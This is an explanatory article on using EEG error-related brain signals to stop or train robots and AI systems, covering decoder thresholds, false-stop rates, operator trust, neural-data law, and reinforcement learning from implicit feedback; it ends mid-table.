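The decoder's threshold should depend on how much worse a missed error is than a false stop. If a false stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed error as a loss of *R*, and the probability that the machine has just erred is *p*, then stopping avoids an expected loss of *p* × *R* and risks an expected loss of 1 − *p*. So the machine should stop whenever *p* is above 1 / (1 + *R*). That threshold is about 5% if a missed error is as bad as 20 false stops, and about 0.5% if it is as bad as 200.

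This works only if *p* reflects the real base rate, and a decoder's output usually reflects the mix of trials in its training data. Suppose a decoder's probabilities are accurate for sessions in which 30% of actions are errors. On a machine where 1% of actions are errors, its odds must be divided by about 42. An output of 90% then corresponds to a true probability of about 17.5%, and stopping at a true probability of 5% requires an output threshold of about 69%.

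The table shows how false stops and missed errors change as the threshold moves, for 10,000 actions of which 100 are errors. It assumes that the scores for errors and for correct actions follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the measured 70% and 86.8%. The last two columns show how much the veto saves compared with having no veto, in units of one false stop.

| TPR | TNR | Errors caught | False stops | Saved if a miss costs 20 | Saved if a miss costs 200 |
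|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 69% | 87 | 3,050 | −1,310 | 14,400 |
| 70% | 86.8% | 70 | 1,307 | 90 | 12,700 |
| 50% | 95% | 50 | 500 | 500 | 9,500 |
| 25% | 99% | 25 | 100 | 390 | 4,800 |
| 7% | 99.9% | 7 | 10 | 140 | 1,500 |

When a miss costs 20 false stops, the measured setting barely breaks even, while a stricter one that misses half of the errors saves five times as much. When a miss costs 200, the most permissive threshold in the table is the best, even though fewer than 3% of its stops would be right. (The bottom rows are the least certain, because they depend on the extreme tail of the curve, and a cough or a clenched jaw can produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve allows.)

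The threshold rules described earlier for the Graz robot arm and for Baxter leave out the base rate, so each would give the same threshold for a robot that errs in 30% of its actions as for one that errs in 1%. The rules were reasonable for those experiments but would not suit a factory.

### False stops per minute

For a robot that moves all day, the number of false stops per minute matters more to the operator than the number per action. In the robot-arm experiment, correct trials lasted 2.02 seconds on average, and 86.8% of them had no false detection. If false detections occur at a constant rate *r* per second, the probability of having none in *t* seconds is e^(−*rt*). Setting e^(−2.02*r*) equal to 0.868 gives a rate of 0.07 per second, or about four false stops per minute.

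This assumes that false detections are equally likely at every moment and that hours of watching are like two seconds of steering, and neither is certain. For the shared decoder that Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) tested, the rates given earlier mean that about 1 to 22 seconds of each minute would contain a false detection, depending on the person, with an average of 10. In 12 of the 16 people, false detections were more common in the seconds just before a programmed error, which all come early in a trial, than in correct trials, although there were only about 40 such seconds per person. Perhaps starting a movement triggers some false detections. In that case, a calm supervisor who only watches might get fewer than four a minute, but a robot that starts and stops constantly might produce more.

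Spüler and Niethammer's video-game decoder for wrong directions falsely flagged about a quarter of the error-free seconds, or 15 a minute. Their decoder for collisions falsely flagged only about two a minute, but it missed nine out of ten collisions.

Scores for single windows can make a continuous decoder look much better than it would be in use. In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*, Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022) classified a window every 50 ms in the pointing-robot experiment described earlier, and the average of TPR and TNR was 91%. If the TNR alone were also 91%, the decoder would wrongly flag 9% of the windows without an error, or almost two per second at 20 windows a second. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so the false flags would come in runs and cause fewer separate stops, but the 91% isn't enough to work out how many.

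The lowest false alarm rate in a live test comes from a competition. *IntEr-HRI Competition* (Chari, Kueper and colleagues) describes a motorised brace (an orthosis) that moved the wearer's arm and occasionally reversed direction for 250 ms, so the wearer felt the error instead of seeing it. Teams trained decoders on recordings from eight people, and three teams then tested theirs live over the internet on one of the eight. Two didn't detect any errors. The winning decoder caught 12 of 20 errors and raised 2 false alarms in 120 movements. *Advancing passive BCIs* (2024), the winning team's own account, adds that the team used the decoder three months after the training recordings without recalibrating it, and had included a simple way of rejecting noisy signals to reduce false alarms.

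A TPR of 60% and a TNR of 98.3% would give a precision of about 27% at a base rate of 1%, five times that of the robot-arm decoder. However, two false alarms in 120 are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to 6%, and so with a precision of roughly 9% to 75%. The test also counted false alarms only during movements, not while the arm was resting. The result is from one person, and a sudden jerk of one's own arm is probably harder to ignore than a robot across the room picking up the wrong screw.

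### Waiting for a second detection

One remedy is to stop the machine only when two detections agree. If the detections were independent, both would occur after 49% of errors (0.7²) and 1.7% of correct actions (0.132²), raising precision at a 1% base rate from 5% to 22%. Requiring three would raise precision to 60%, but in 10,000 actions with 100 errors, the system would catch 34 errors and miss 66, with about 23 false stops.

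The detections are unlikely to be independent. The robot-arm decoder already required two consecutive windows to agree, but the windows shared 96% of their data, and the 86.8% was measured with that check in place. Longer gaps between windows would help against passing noise such as a blink, but not when the person really did react to a correct action, for instance because the robot moved faster than usual. A second window, or a second sensor on the same person, would record the same reaction. If half of the first false detections came with a second one, the false detection rate would be 6.6%. Even if no additional errors were missed, precision would only reach about 10%.

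A secondary ErrP is better in this respect because a new event causes it. But it comes only after the robot has stopped or changed course, so it can cancel a false stop but can't prevent one.

### Looking only when an error is likely

The decoder could also examine fewer moments. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* compared the two approaches in a live session where a robot learned people's preferences from their ErrPs. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers examined only the windows in which an error could have become visible, and 70% when they ran the decoder along the whole movement. (Roughly one trial in six was wrong, so a decoder that never flagged anything might also have scored about 83%, and the drop is more informative than either number.)

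Many machines can also estimate how unsure they are about an action, and that estimate could supply *b* in Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot that errs 1% of the time marks 10% of its actions as doubtful, and these include half of its errors. The base rate among doubtful actions is then 5%. If the decoder could stop only those actions, precision would be 22%, with 35 errors caught and about 125 false stops in 10,000 actions. Requiring two independent detections gives similar precision, with more errors caught but more false stops, and it needs a second brain signal. The system could also monitor the other 90% of actions with a much stricter threshold.

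This depends on the machine's uncertainty being high when it is likely to be wrong. A robot that picks up the wrong part because a label was wrong may register no uncertainty, and a human veto would be most valuable for such confident errors. When uncertainty is high, a simpler option is to have the machine ask for confirmation before it acts.

### Letting a hand confirm

*EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023) reports how well eight people wearing the same brace could flag errors without a decoder. They squeezed an air-filled ball whenever they felt an error. They squeezed after 471 of 480 errors and 5 times during about 1,920 correct movements, for a TPR of 98.1% and a TNR of 99.7%. If those rates held at a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 79%. The median squeeze came 0.72 seconds after the error, which is about how long the ErrP decoders in the previous section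 took.

Requiring both a squeeze and an ErrP to stop the machine makes little sense. With the robot-arm decoder's rates, and assuming independence, adding the EEG requirement would remove about 22 of the 26 false stops that squeezes alone would produce in 10,000 actions, but it would miss 29 of the 98 errors they would catch. The machine would also have to wait for the slower of the two signals.

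It is more sensible to let the EEG pause the machine and have the operator decide by hand whether to resume, much as the drilling robot's operators did with gestures. Each false detection then causes only a short pause. At four a minute and one second each, the robot would stand still for about 7% of the time, which may be tolerable in some jobs. The larger problem may be that the operator has to make that decision every 14 seconds, which removes the signal's main attraction, that it needs no command.

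In the competition's live test, two sets of movements included the squeeze and two didn't. The winning decoder caught 6 out of 10 errors in each case. The sample is tiny, but the result mildly eases the earlier worry that a decoder trained on people who press something at every error might be detecting the press rather than the brain's response to the error.

### Several people watching

More observers could raise both the TPR and the TNR. Suppose five people watch the same robot, each with a decoder that has the robot-arm decoder's rates, and the decoders' mistakes are independent. A rule that stops the robot when at least three decoders agree has a TPR of 84% and a TNR of 98.1%, and its precision at a base rate of 1% is 31%. Requiring four out of five gives a TPR of 53% and a precision of 80%. Unlike waiting for repeated detections from one person, the three-of-five rule catches more errors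 than a single decoder, but it requires five people to watch one robot.

Observers' mistakes may well not be independent, especially if they all trust the same machine. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), Baker, Hinton and colleagues tested a related idea with a different brain signal. Seventeen people, each working alone in virtual reality, looked down from a drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. An AI system framed each object in red for a target or blue for anything else, and the researchers told participants that it was sometimes wrong. The scene was dark in half of the blocks. The researchers later simulated teams of two, four, six and eight by combining the answers and EEG that different people had produced for the same object, using every possible group of each size.

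In the dark blocks, when the AI was wrong, the average person was right only 43.5% of the time. A majority vote was right 46.5% of the time with two people and 42.6% with eight, because members followed the same wrong cue and adding people made the shared mistake more likely. Weighting the votes by how confident people felt raised the figure to 54.4%. A team of eight that used only EEG was right 68.3% of the time, but the best individual in each group averaged 82.6%.

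The EEG classifier relied mostly on activity at the back of the head about 270 ms after the frame appeared, which is an early visual response and not an ErrP. This activity differed between targets and other objects even in people who went on to follow the wrong cue, so the EEG still held information about what they had seen. The signal over the front of the head around the time of the button press was weaker in people who followed the AI than in people who resisted it. That is a concern for a veto based on ErrPs, which are strongest over the front and middle of the scalp. Supervisors who accept a machine's mistake may all fail to produce the signal at the same time, in which case adding more supervisors wouldn't help.

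Pooling the visual signal worked roughly as expected. Accuracy rose from 60.7% with two people to 68.3% with eight, compared with the about 71% that a simple model with fully independent signals would predict.

The result also depends on how often the AI errs. Baker and colleagues report accuracies for all trials together and for trials with right and wrong cues, which imply that the AI was wrong about 17% of the time. They also imply that the EEG team was right on about 96% of the trials with a correct cue, against 99% for the majority vote. The EEG team is therefore 26 points more accurate than the vote when the AI is wrong and 3 points less accurate when it is right, so it does better overall only if the AI errs on more than about one trial in ten. With an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, the vote would score 98.4% and the EEG team 95.8%. The EEG would be better used as a second opinion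 that prompts the team to think again, as the researchers propose.

These teams were simulated, and their millions of decisions all come from the same 17 people. The paper also describes applying each person's tuned classifier to all of that person's trials. If those included trials used to train it, the EEG figures are too high.

### What false stops do to the operator

The Graz researchers hid false detections from their participants. In their 2020 paper, they worried that people who saw many of them would disengage and produce different ErrPs. In 2019, however, they had suggested that showing people every detection would do no harm and might help them adapt their behaviour. They haven't tested either view. People did experience false detections with Baxter and the drilling robot, but the sessions were limited in length and there was no comparison group that didn't experience them.

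At a base rate of 1%, the robot makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions, and the veto adds about 1,300 false stops. The operator then sees something go wrong in about 14% of actions instead of 1%, mostly because of the veto. ErrPs shrink when errors become common, so the veto could weaken the signal it depends on. A false stop is also a machine error that the person notices, so it may produce an ErrP. Unless the system treats detections just after a stop differently, it could mistake that ErrP for a reaction to another robot error.

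People who work with alarms that are usually false tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. An ErrP veto stops the machine without needing a response, so the effect would show up in other ways. If the operator has to press a key to resume, resuming is correct after 95 of every 100 stops, and they may soon press the key without looking, even after the five correct stops. Baker and colleagues' participants did something similar with a cue that was right about 83% of the time, following it in the dark even when it was wrong. The operator might also take the cap off, which would end the false stops but leave every error undetected.

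## Does the signal mean that the machine is wrong?

An ErrP is evidence of an event that the person didn't expect or didn't want. In most experiments this is as good as evidence of a machine error, because participants know the right answer and the machine's action either matches it or doesn't. At work, a correct action can surprise the supervisor and an error can go unnoticed, so a veto based on ErrPs would tend to stop the correct action and let the error through.

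### Error, conflict or surprise

Researchers disagree about what sets off the response. One theory is that the brain compares the movement command it sent with the one it should have sent. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who only watch send no command and still respond. In their 2017 review, Somon and colleagues describe a later theory, based on reinforcement learning, in which dopamine-releasing brain cells signal whether events turn out better or worse than expected, and the voltage dips when they turn out worse. A newer theory, called prediction of response outcome, holds that the response is largest when a predicted outcome fails to occur, even if what happens instead is welcome.

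Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues proposed that the response marks a conflict between rival actions. Someone who hurriedly presses the left key while still working out that the right key was correct has both actions active at once. This explains slips in the arrow task well, but it is harder to apply to someone who is only watching a robot and isn't preparing any action.

For a veto, the choice of theory matters most when a machine does something good that nobody expected. If the response marks only bad outcomes, the machine can carry on, but if it marks any failed prediction, the veto will stop a robot that takes a better route than its supervisor expected.

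Most experiments can't separate the response to a machine being wrong from the response to a rare event, because the machine's errors are rare in them. According to *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller*, a brain response called the P300 follows unexpected, rare or particularly informative stimuli, and some researchers think the positive wave after an error is simply a P300.

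One way to separate the effect of an error from the effect of a rare event is to make errors more common than correct actions. Pezzetta and co-workers did this in virtual reality with an avatar that got its action wrong 70% of the time. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) report in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* that the avatar's errors produced more theta activity (a rhythm of four to eight cycles per second) at the front and middle of the scalp than its correct actions did. Correct actions were rarer, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

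The rarity of a mistake still has a large effect on the signal. In de Visser and colleagues' arrow task, people watched some algorithms that were right 90% of the time and others that were right only 60% of the time. In both cases, a mistake appeared as a small circle lighting up on the wrong side of the screen. The positive wave at about 300 ms was 6.1 µV larger after a mistake than after a correct choice for the 90% algorithms, but only 2.4 µV larger for the 60% algorithms.

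The response probably reflects both error and surprise, in proportions that nobody has established for robots. Surprise limits how well a veto can work, however good the decoder. Suppose a robot performs 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong and another 500 are right but puzzling, such as skipping a screw that its sensors show is already tight. If all 600 surprise the supervisor, a perfect decoder of surprise would stop the robot 600 times, and 100 of those stops would be correct, a precision of 17%.

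Even a pure error signal would depend on what the supervisor believes. If they wrongly think the red wire goes on the left, they will see a mistake when the robot correctly puts it on the right. But if a robot has stuck every label slightly too low for a week, the supervisor may have come to expect it, and the next low label may produce little response.

### Errors that nobody notices

*EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on noticing errors. Sixteen people used a joystick to steer a cursor to a target, in three sessions that were on average 46 and 30 days apart. In 30% of the trials the computer rotated the cursor's direction of travel, so that it veered to one side. In the third session the rotation ranged from 3° to 60°, and after each trial participants answered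 "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether they had noticed a rotation.

On average, people began to answer "maybe" at a rotation of 8° and "yes" at 12°. The researchers applied a decoder trained on the first two sessions to the EEG from the moment of each possible error. It flagged 90% of the "yes" trials, 22% of the "maybe" trials and 7% of the "no" trials. The "no" group includes all the unrotated trials that people judged correctly, so the 7% is mostly an ordinary false alarm rate. The waves were smaller and later in "maybe" trials than in "yes" trials.

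The decoder also tended to be more sensitive for people who were better at seeing the errors. Iwane and colleagues estimated the smallest rotation each person could detect half the time, once from the EEG alone and once from the person's answers. Across 16 people, the two estimates correlated at 0.60, which is fairly strong but has a wide margin of error.

A veto built on this signal would therefore miss roughly the same errors as the person watching. The early dip may be an exception. According to the 2017 review by Somon and colleagues, it seems to be automatic, so in principle it could reveal an error before the person knows about it. But it is also the part of the signal that shrinks most when a machine makes the mistake, and the cursor experiment gives little evidence that a decoder can detect errors people don't see.

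Some errors have no visible sign. If a program enters a plausible but wrong dose in a patient's record, a nurse reading the screen will have no reason to react. The signal also can't help when the supervisor is looking at something else.

### Small errors, large errors and training

The response also grows with the size of the error. In the first two sessions of the cursor experiment, which used rotations of 20°, 40° and 60°, larger rotations produced larger and earlier waves, and the decoder detected a larger share of those errors. The detection rates are from the second session, with a decoder trained on data from the first.

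| Rotation | Flagged with a known starting time | Flagged in continuous detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 62% | 35% |
| 40° | 88% | 60% |
| 60° | 94% | 72% |
| None (left alone) | 94% | 95% |

In the third session, the decoder's estimated probability of an error rose steadily up to about 30° and then levelled off. This may explain why Spüler and Niethammer couldn't tell a 45° deviation from a 180° one, since both lie beyond that point. A robot could in principle slow down after a weak response and stop after a strong one, but it could only distinguish small errors from moderate ones, not moderate errors from large ones.

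The strength of the response depends on how large the error looks to the person watching. A 3° slip by a surgical robot could injure someone yet produce a weak response, while a robot that waves its arm in a wide, harmless arc would produce a strong one. A threshold tuned to strong ErrPs would therefore favor conspicuous errors, which people are also most likely to stop by hand.

Unlike the earlier studies, the same experiment also allows a comparison of speed. Participants began to correct the cursor with the joystick about 0.3 seconds after a rotation, while the live decoder detected the error after about 0.85 seconds. Their lead of more than half a second came in the easiest case for a manual response, because their hands were already on the joystick. Iwane and colleagues therefore suggest the decoder for people with severe motor disabilities, who may be too slow to correct an error before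 the decoder detects it.

If the main limit is what people notice, training them to notice more might help. *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people practised the cursor task on five consecutive days. One group said after each trial whether they had seen a rotation and were told whether they were right. The other group saw whether the computer had found an ErrP in their EEG. According to Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors*, which reprints the study's abstract, the EEG group learned faster at 3° and performed better at 6°, though they didn't learn faster at 6°. The positive wave also grew over the five days.

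The website's commentary claims that the interface picks up errors people haven't consciously noticed, but the abstract doesn't support this, as it describes the positive wave as a reflection of conscious awareness. A more modest reading is that the feedback helped people learn to trust faint impressions they already had. This would be useful for a veto only if trained people didn't also start reacting to more of the machine's correct actions. The participants were also steering the cursor themselves, so the gain may not carry over to watching a robot.

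### Busy, bored and trusting supervisors

Even an obvious error can produce a weak ErrP if the supervisor is distracted. *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior* (John, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the mental arithmetic experiment mentioned in the section on real machines. Twenty-four people guided an industrial robot arm, made for blasting surfaces clean, towards a target on a screen while solving an arithmetic problem. The problems used one-digit numbers in the easy condition, two-digit numbers in the medium one, and three-digit numbers with carrying or borrowing in the hard one. In some trials the arm hit an invisible obstacle and stopped suddenly. Both the early dip and the later positive wave shrank with each step up in difficulty.

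The published statistics make it hard to tell how much of the positive wave remained during the hard sums. The paper reports a significant error effect there, but its test value (t = 1.08 with 23 degrees of freedom) would normally be far from significant. A weaker jolt when the arm stopped could also explain part of the shrinkage more simply than a loss of attention, because people doing harder sums pushed the arm less firmly and moved it more slowly. The positive wave was larger when people pushed harder (a correlation of 0.79), which fits both explanations equally well.

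John and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the size of both waves from the two seconds of EEG before the arm stopped. If that works for new people, a system could warn that its supervisor is unlikely to produce a usable ErrP, and the robot could slow down until the supervisor is less busy. This may be a better use of the EEG than the veto, because the warning doesn't have to arrive within half a second.

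Supervisors of reliable machines usually have too little to do. As a result, people who only monitor an automated system lose track of what it is doing and become slower to notice faults and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Somon and colleagues cite the crash of an Air France flight from Rio to Paris, which killed 228 people, as an example. They also cite earlier evidence that people's minds wander more after only 20 minutes of supervising an automated system.

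Their own experiment used an aviation simulator. An aircraft on a radar screen flew towards an obstacle, and the system announced whether the aircraft would turn left or right. The turn was wrong if other obstacles lay on that side. The display froze, and after a second the person clicked "correct" or "error". Eighteen people each judged 300 decisions, 40% of them wrong, over two sessions of about 75 minutes.

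People judged 97.6% of the decisions correctly and were as accurate at the end of a session as at the start, although they grew sleepier (from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale) and more bored (from 4.1 to 6.3 on a scale of 0 to 10). Their brain responses were less dependable. The clearest difference was in a positive wave between 530 and 610 ms, which was smaller after errors than after correct decisions, although the researchers had expected larger waves after errors. The early dip was only 0.7 µV deeper after errors, and the main statistical test didn't detect that difference. A decoder trained on the arrow task might have misclassified these responses.

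Theta activity separated errors from correct decisions better. It was higher after errors than after correct decisions from 160 to 450 ms, but its response to errors weakened over the session, and the difference was statistically clear only in the first blocks. Each person contributed at most 40 errors each to the early and late blocks, so a smaller difference may have persisted. Somon and colleagues also excluded every decision that the person had misjudged. Even so, people could still recognise errors almost every time while producing a weaker signal of them. A mouse click would have been a more reliable veto for them, at least with a frozen display and unlimited time to answer.

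The response also varies with trust, which could work for or against a veto. De Visser and colleagues told participants that top programmers had written two algorithms and poor programmers had written two others. In each pair, one algorithm was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. After each block, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 9. The cover stories influenced the ratings only at first, and after that people judged each algorithm by its performance. The positive wave after an error was larger when trust was higher, but the relationship was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.18). The early dip did not vary with either trust or reliability.

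People trust a reliable algorithm more, but its errors are also rarer, so the experiment can't show whether trust by itself enlarges the wave. Under either explanation, an error by a machine that people distrust would produce a weaker signal. But supervisors might watch a distrusted machine more closely and stop watching a trusted one. The experiment was unlikely to detect this because it asked people every 8 to 24 trials whether the last choice had been right, which kept them attentive. Over a long shift with a trusted robot, the larger response to each noticed error would have to make up for the errors that a complacent supervisor misses.

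### Wrong statements and open questions

Many machines now produce text, and their errors are false statements instead of visible movements. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) tested whether EEG could detect a reader's reaction to a false statement. Thirteen people read 160 simple statements one word at a time. Half were false, and the last word always determined whether the statement was true ("A baby cat is called a puppy"). A decoder separated true from false with 66% accuracy in calibration (chance was about 50%) and did worse on the held-out data. With all the EEG components included, calibration accuracy was above chance for 12 of the 13 people.

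These were favorable conditions. The statements were common knowledge, everyone read at the same pace, and the researchers removed the roughly 6% of trials in which the reader's answer didn't match the facts or the reader was unsure. Someone reading a chatbot's answer moves at their own speed and can reach a false claim in the middle of a sentence. They also often ask the question because they don't know the answer, and in that case the EEG can't reveal a mistake.

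The same participants also read moral statements after watching news clips on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. The researchers had chosen people with similar views on these topics so they could write statements the participants would agree or disagree with. The decoder distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy in calibration. But the charged words always came last in the sentence, after a short pause, and stayed on the screen longer than the neutral words, which came from the middle of sentences. Position and timing may therefore explain some of the accuracy.

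It couldn't separate agreement from disagreement. With all EEG components included, only one of the 13 people had a calibration result above chance. A veto needs this distinction because a system that detects only that a statement is important to the reader, and not whether the reader approves of it, has no basis for stopping.

For some decisions, the person cannot check the answer. In another experiment, 34 people judged whether each of 560 faces was real or AI-generated, then saw a verdict they believed came from an AI system. They were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers had programmed the verdicts to disagree with them on a quarter of the trials. Disagreement produced a dip about 290 ms after the verdict appeared and positive waves at about 460 and 700 ms, much like an ErrP. The dip was larger if the person had just called the face fake, and the late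 wave was larger if they had called it real. Changes in how reliable people rated the AI were related to EEG activity from before its verdict appeared, which suggests that their confidence in their own judgment influenced how they saw the AI.

Here the signal marks disagreement with a guess. How much such a signal is worth as a veto depends on who is more often right. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the person is

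*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

This is above one half only if *h* is larger than *a*. If a person guesses at faces and is right 50% of the time, while the machine is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten vetoes would be wrong. If the person were right 80% of the time and the machine 95%, about 83% of the vetoes would still stop a correct answer. Vetoes can still be worthwhile when a missed error is very harmful (see the section on false stops), but it wouldn't be reasonable to treat each one as a sign that the machine had failed.

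### Is an involuntary reaction a decision?

An ErrP is involuntary, like a flinch. Criminal law generally holds people responsible for voluntary acts, and under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, a reflex or convulsion is not a voluntary act. By that standard, an operator whose ErrP stops a robot has not chosen to stop it. It would be odd to blame them if the stop ruins a batch of medicine, and almost as odd to credit them if it saves someone's hand.

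The opposite view is that people can decide in advance what their reactions will do. Many trains have a control that applies the brakes if the driver lets go of it. A driver who faints doesn't choose to stop the train, but it stops because of a decision that the railway made and the driver accepted. An operator who agrees to let ErrPs stop a robot can be in the same position. A skilled worker's first reaction also seems to be more than a reflex, since years of practice have shaped it, and most people would say that a driver who brakes without thinking has acted.

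A released train handle has one clear meaning, but an ErrP has several, which weakens the comparison. The decoder flagged 22% of the trials in which participants in the cursor experiment answered "maybe". These participants were undecided, and a lower threshold would have turned more of their doubts into stops. Whoever sets the threshold, usually an engineer or a manager, therefore makes part of each decision. If operators are to be responsible for the stops, they should at least know how the threshold was chosen and be able to change it.

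Responsibility for missed errors is harder to assign, because a missing ErrP is poor evidence that a supervisor failed to notice something. If a robot crushes a part while the operator watches and the log shows no ErrP, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the operator wasn't paying attention. Decoders miss errors even when people are paying attention, and the cursor experiment suggests that they miss small errors most often. In the simulator study, people gave the right answer almost every time while the brain signal faded.

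Most of these difficulties are smaller if a person can override the signal in both directions. A physical stop button has to work whatever the EEG indicates, and the operator has to be able to restart the robot after a false stop. The ErrP then serves as an alert, and the operator decides what to do. Similarly, the EU's AI Act calls for human overseers of high-risk systems who can disregard or reverse the system's output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. However, an override only helps when there is time to use it, and it doesn't prevent an operator from restarting the robot out of habit.

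### Consent and neural data at work

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* points out that passive interfaces can decode mental states without the user being aware of it. This makes the ErrP attractive but also makes consent difficult. A worker who agrees to wear a cap that can stop a robot has not necessarily agreed to everything else the recording can reveal. De Visser and colleagues propose using the positive wave to measure trust without asking people, and John and colleagues want to predict when a worker's awareness of errors is low. Both ideas could make a workplace safer, but they could also give an employer a running record of who is tired, bored or skeptical of the new machine.

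Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be free, and regulators doubt that it usually is when workers could lose their jobs for refusing. An employer would so probably need another legal ground for recording workers' brain activity, such as a real safety need that less intrusive equipment can't meet. The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It is debatable whether surprise at a robot's mistake counts as an emotion. A safety stop would probably fall under the exception, but using the same recordings to compare workers' attentiveness might not.

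Colorado and California both amended their privacy laws in 2024 to cover neural data. Colorado's law protects people as consumers but not as employees, so it does little for a factory worker in an EEG cap. California's law does cover employees, but it mainly lets people limit how a company uses their sensitive data and doesn't require the company to ask permission first.

There is a case for giving employers some latitude to require the cap. Companies already require helmets, and some monitor truck drivers' eyes for signs of sleepiness, partly to protect other people. If an ErrP veto prevented injuries to colleagues, a worker's refusal to wear the cap would affect them too. But this argument depends on the veto working. Current decoders produce false stops and miss errors, so an employer would struggle to show that a cap protects anyone better than a button or a light curtain.

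A company could limit the intrusion by processing the EEG inside the cap, sending out only the stop signal and deleting the recording at once. That would keep anyone from using the data to judge the worker's mood or loyalty, but engineers would lose the recordings they need to adapt the decoder to that worker, and nobody could check whether a disputed stop followed a real ErrP.

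## Should the signal stop the machine at once or teach it over time?

A decoder that is too unreliable to stop a machine can still teach it. A stop depends on one EEG reading, while a learning machine can combine readings from many repetitions of the same mistake, and the decoder's errors largely cancel if they are independent. However, the machine has to make the mistake several times first. Most of the live robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed used the signal to teach the robot.

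### The brain response as a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward. Engineers usually write the reward themselves. The simplest kind, a sparse reward, adds points for finishing the task and subtracts them for collisions. It doesn't score the hundreds of movements in between, so a robot arm that starts by moving at random may never finish the task and never learn. A dense reward scores every movement, but someone has to design it for each task. A person watching the robot could supply a dense reward without that design work, because they react to each movement that looks wrong.

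Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, give a formula for adding this reaction to a sparse reward. At each step *t* the decoder outputs a probability *p* that the person saw an error, and the program computes

human feedback = 0.5 − *p*

total reward = task reward + α × human feedback

If *p* is 0.8, the feedback is −0.3, a penalty. If *p* is 0.2, the feedback is +0.3. An undecided reading of 0.5 gives zero feedback. The weight α sets how much the brain signal matters compared with the task reward.

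Suppose a robot can hand a worker a knife handle first or blade first, and it has no information about which is right. The decoder is right 70% of the time in both cases and outputs only "error" (*p* = 1) or "no error" (*p* = 0). As a veto, it would miss three out of ten blade-first handovers and interrupt three out of ten good ones. As a teaching signal, it would give blade-first handovers an average feedback of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and handle-first ones an average of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. The chance that most readings of blade-first handovers are "error" rises from 70% after one handover to 84% after five, 92% after 11 and 97% after 21.

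The gap between the two averages is TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.4 here. Any decoder whose two rates sum to more than 100% can therefore teach the machine eventually, but a weak one needs many more repetitions. The drilling robot's decoder, at about 54%, would need about 30 times as many as this one.

A low base rate of errors badly weakens a veto but doesn't change the gap. Rare errors still slow learning, because a robot that makes a particular mistake once in 100 actions needs about 1,100 actions to collect 11 readings of it.

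*Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* supports the principle with live experiments in which the devices learned from decoders only slightly better than this one.

### Learning what a gesture means

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Su Kyoung Kim and her co-workers used live EEG to teach a robot the meaning of hand gestures. The robot had no built-in link between gestures and movements. A person made a gesture, the robot chose a movement, and the person watched. If the decoder found an ErrP, the program treated the movement as a bad choice for that gesture. Otherwise, it treated the movement as a good choice. Seven people taught a simulated robot this way. In a second scenario, people chose their own gestures for a real robot, which still learned which movement each one meant.

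The robot started out guessing, so it made many errors at first and fewer as it learned, and nobody had to stage them. A wrong movement did no harm, so the robot could repeat it. The decoder was unusually good, so the experiment doesn't show how good a decoder must be to teach gestures.

Each gesture also led to one movement, so it was clear which choice an ErrP referred to. This is much harder to tell when an arm moves continuously. If its controller makes 20 decisions a second and the brain response arrives half a second after the error, the controller has made ten more decisions by then, and the program has to work out which one to penalise. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) is one of a group of studies that used only simple navigation tasks. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training AI models on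 brain data, lists the gesture experiment among several in which error or reward signals from EEG guided a robot's learning. It also finds little research that uses the brain's more abstract judgments of value this way.

### Simulated arms and replayed brain signals

In 2025, a group at Korea University used EEG to train a simulated robot arm on a harder task, reaching an object and carrying it to a goal on a cluttered table. Nobody watched the arm as it learned. Instead, the researchers replayed EEG from a public dataset of 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot make mistakes.

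Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained robot arms to pick up a red can and avoid a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. They compared a sparse reward, a dense reward that also scored how closely the arm followed a near-ideal path, and a sparse reward combined with feedback from error-related potentials (ErrPs). Each arm trained for 150 episodes of 1,000 steps. In the last third of training, the arms with only the sparse reward never succeeded, those with added ErrP feedback succeeded 39% of the time, and those with the dense reward succeeded 54% of the time.

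The researchers call the ErrP result comparable to the dense reward, which is generous for a gap of 15 percentage points, although success varied widely between runs. The arms learned best with a feedback weight of 0.7, the highest of the three tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7).

Four months later, Kim, Shin and Jang tested the weight more finely on a similar task with 250,000 training steps.

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
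|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 22% | 2.54 |
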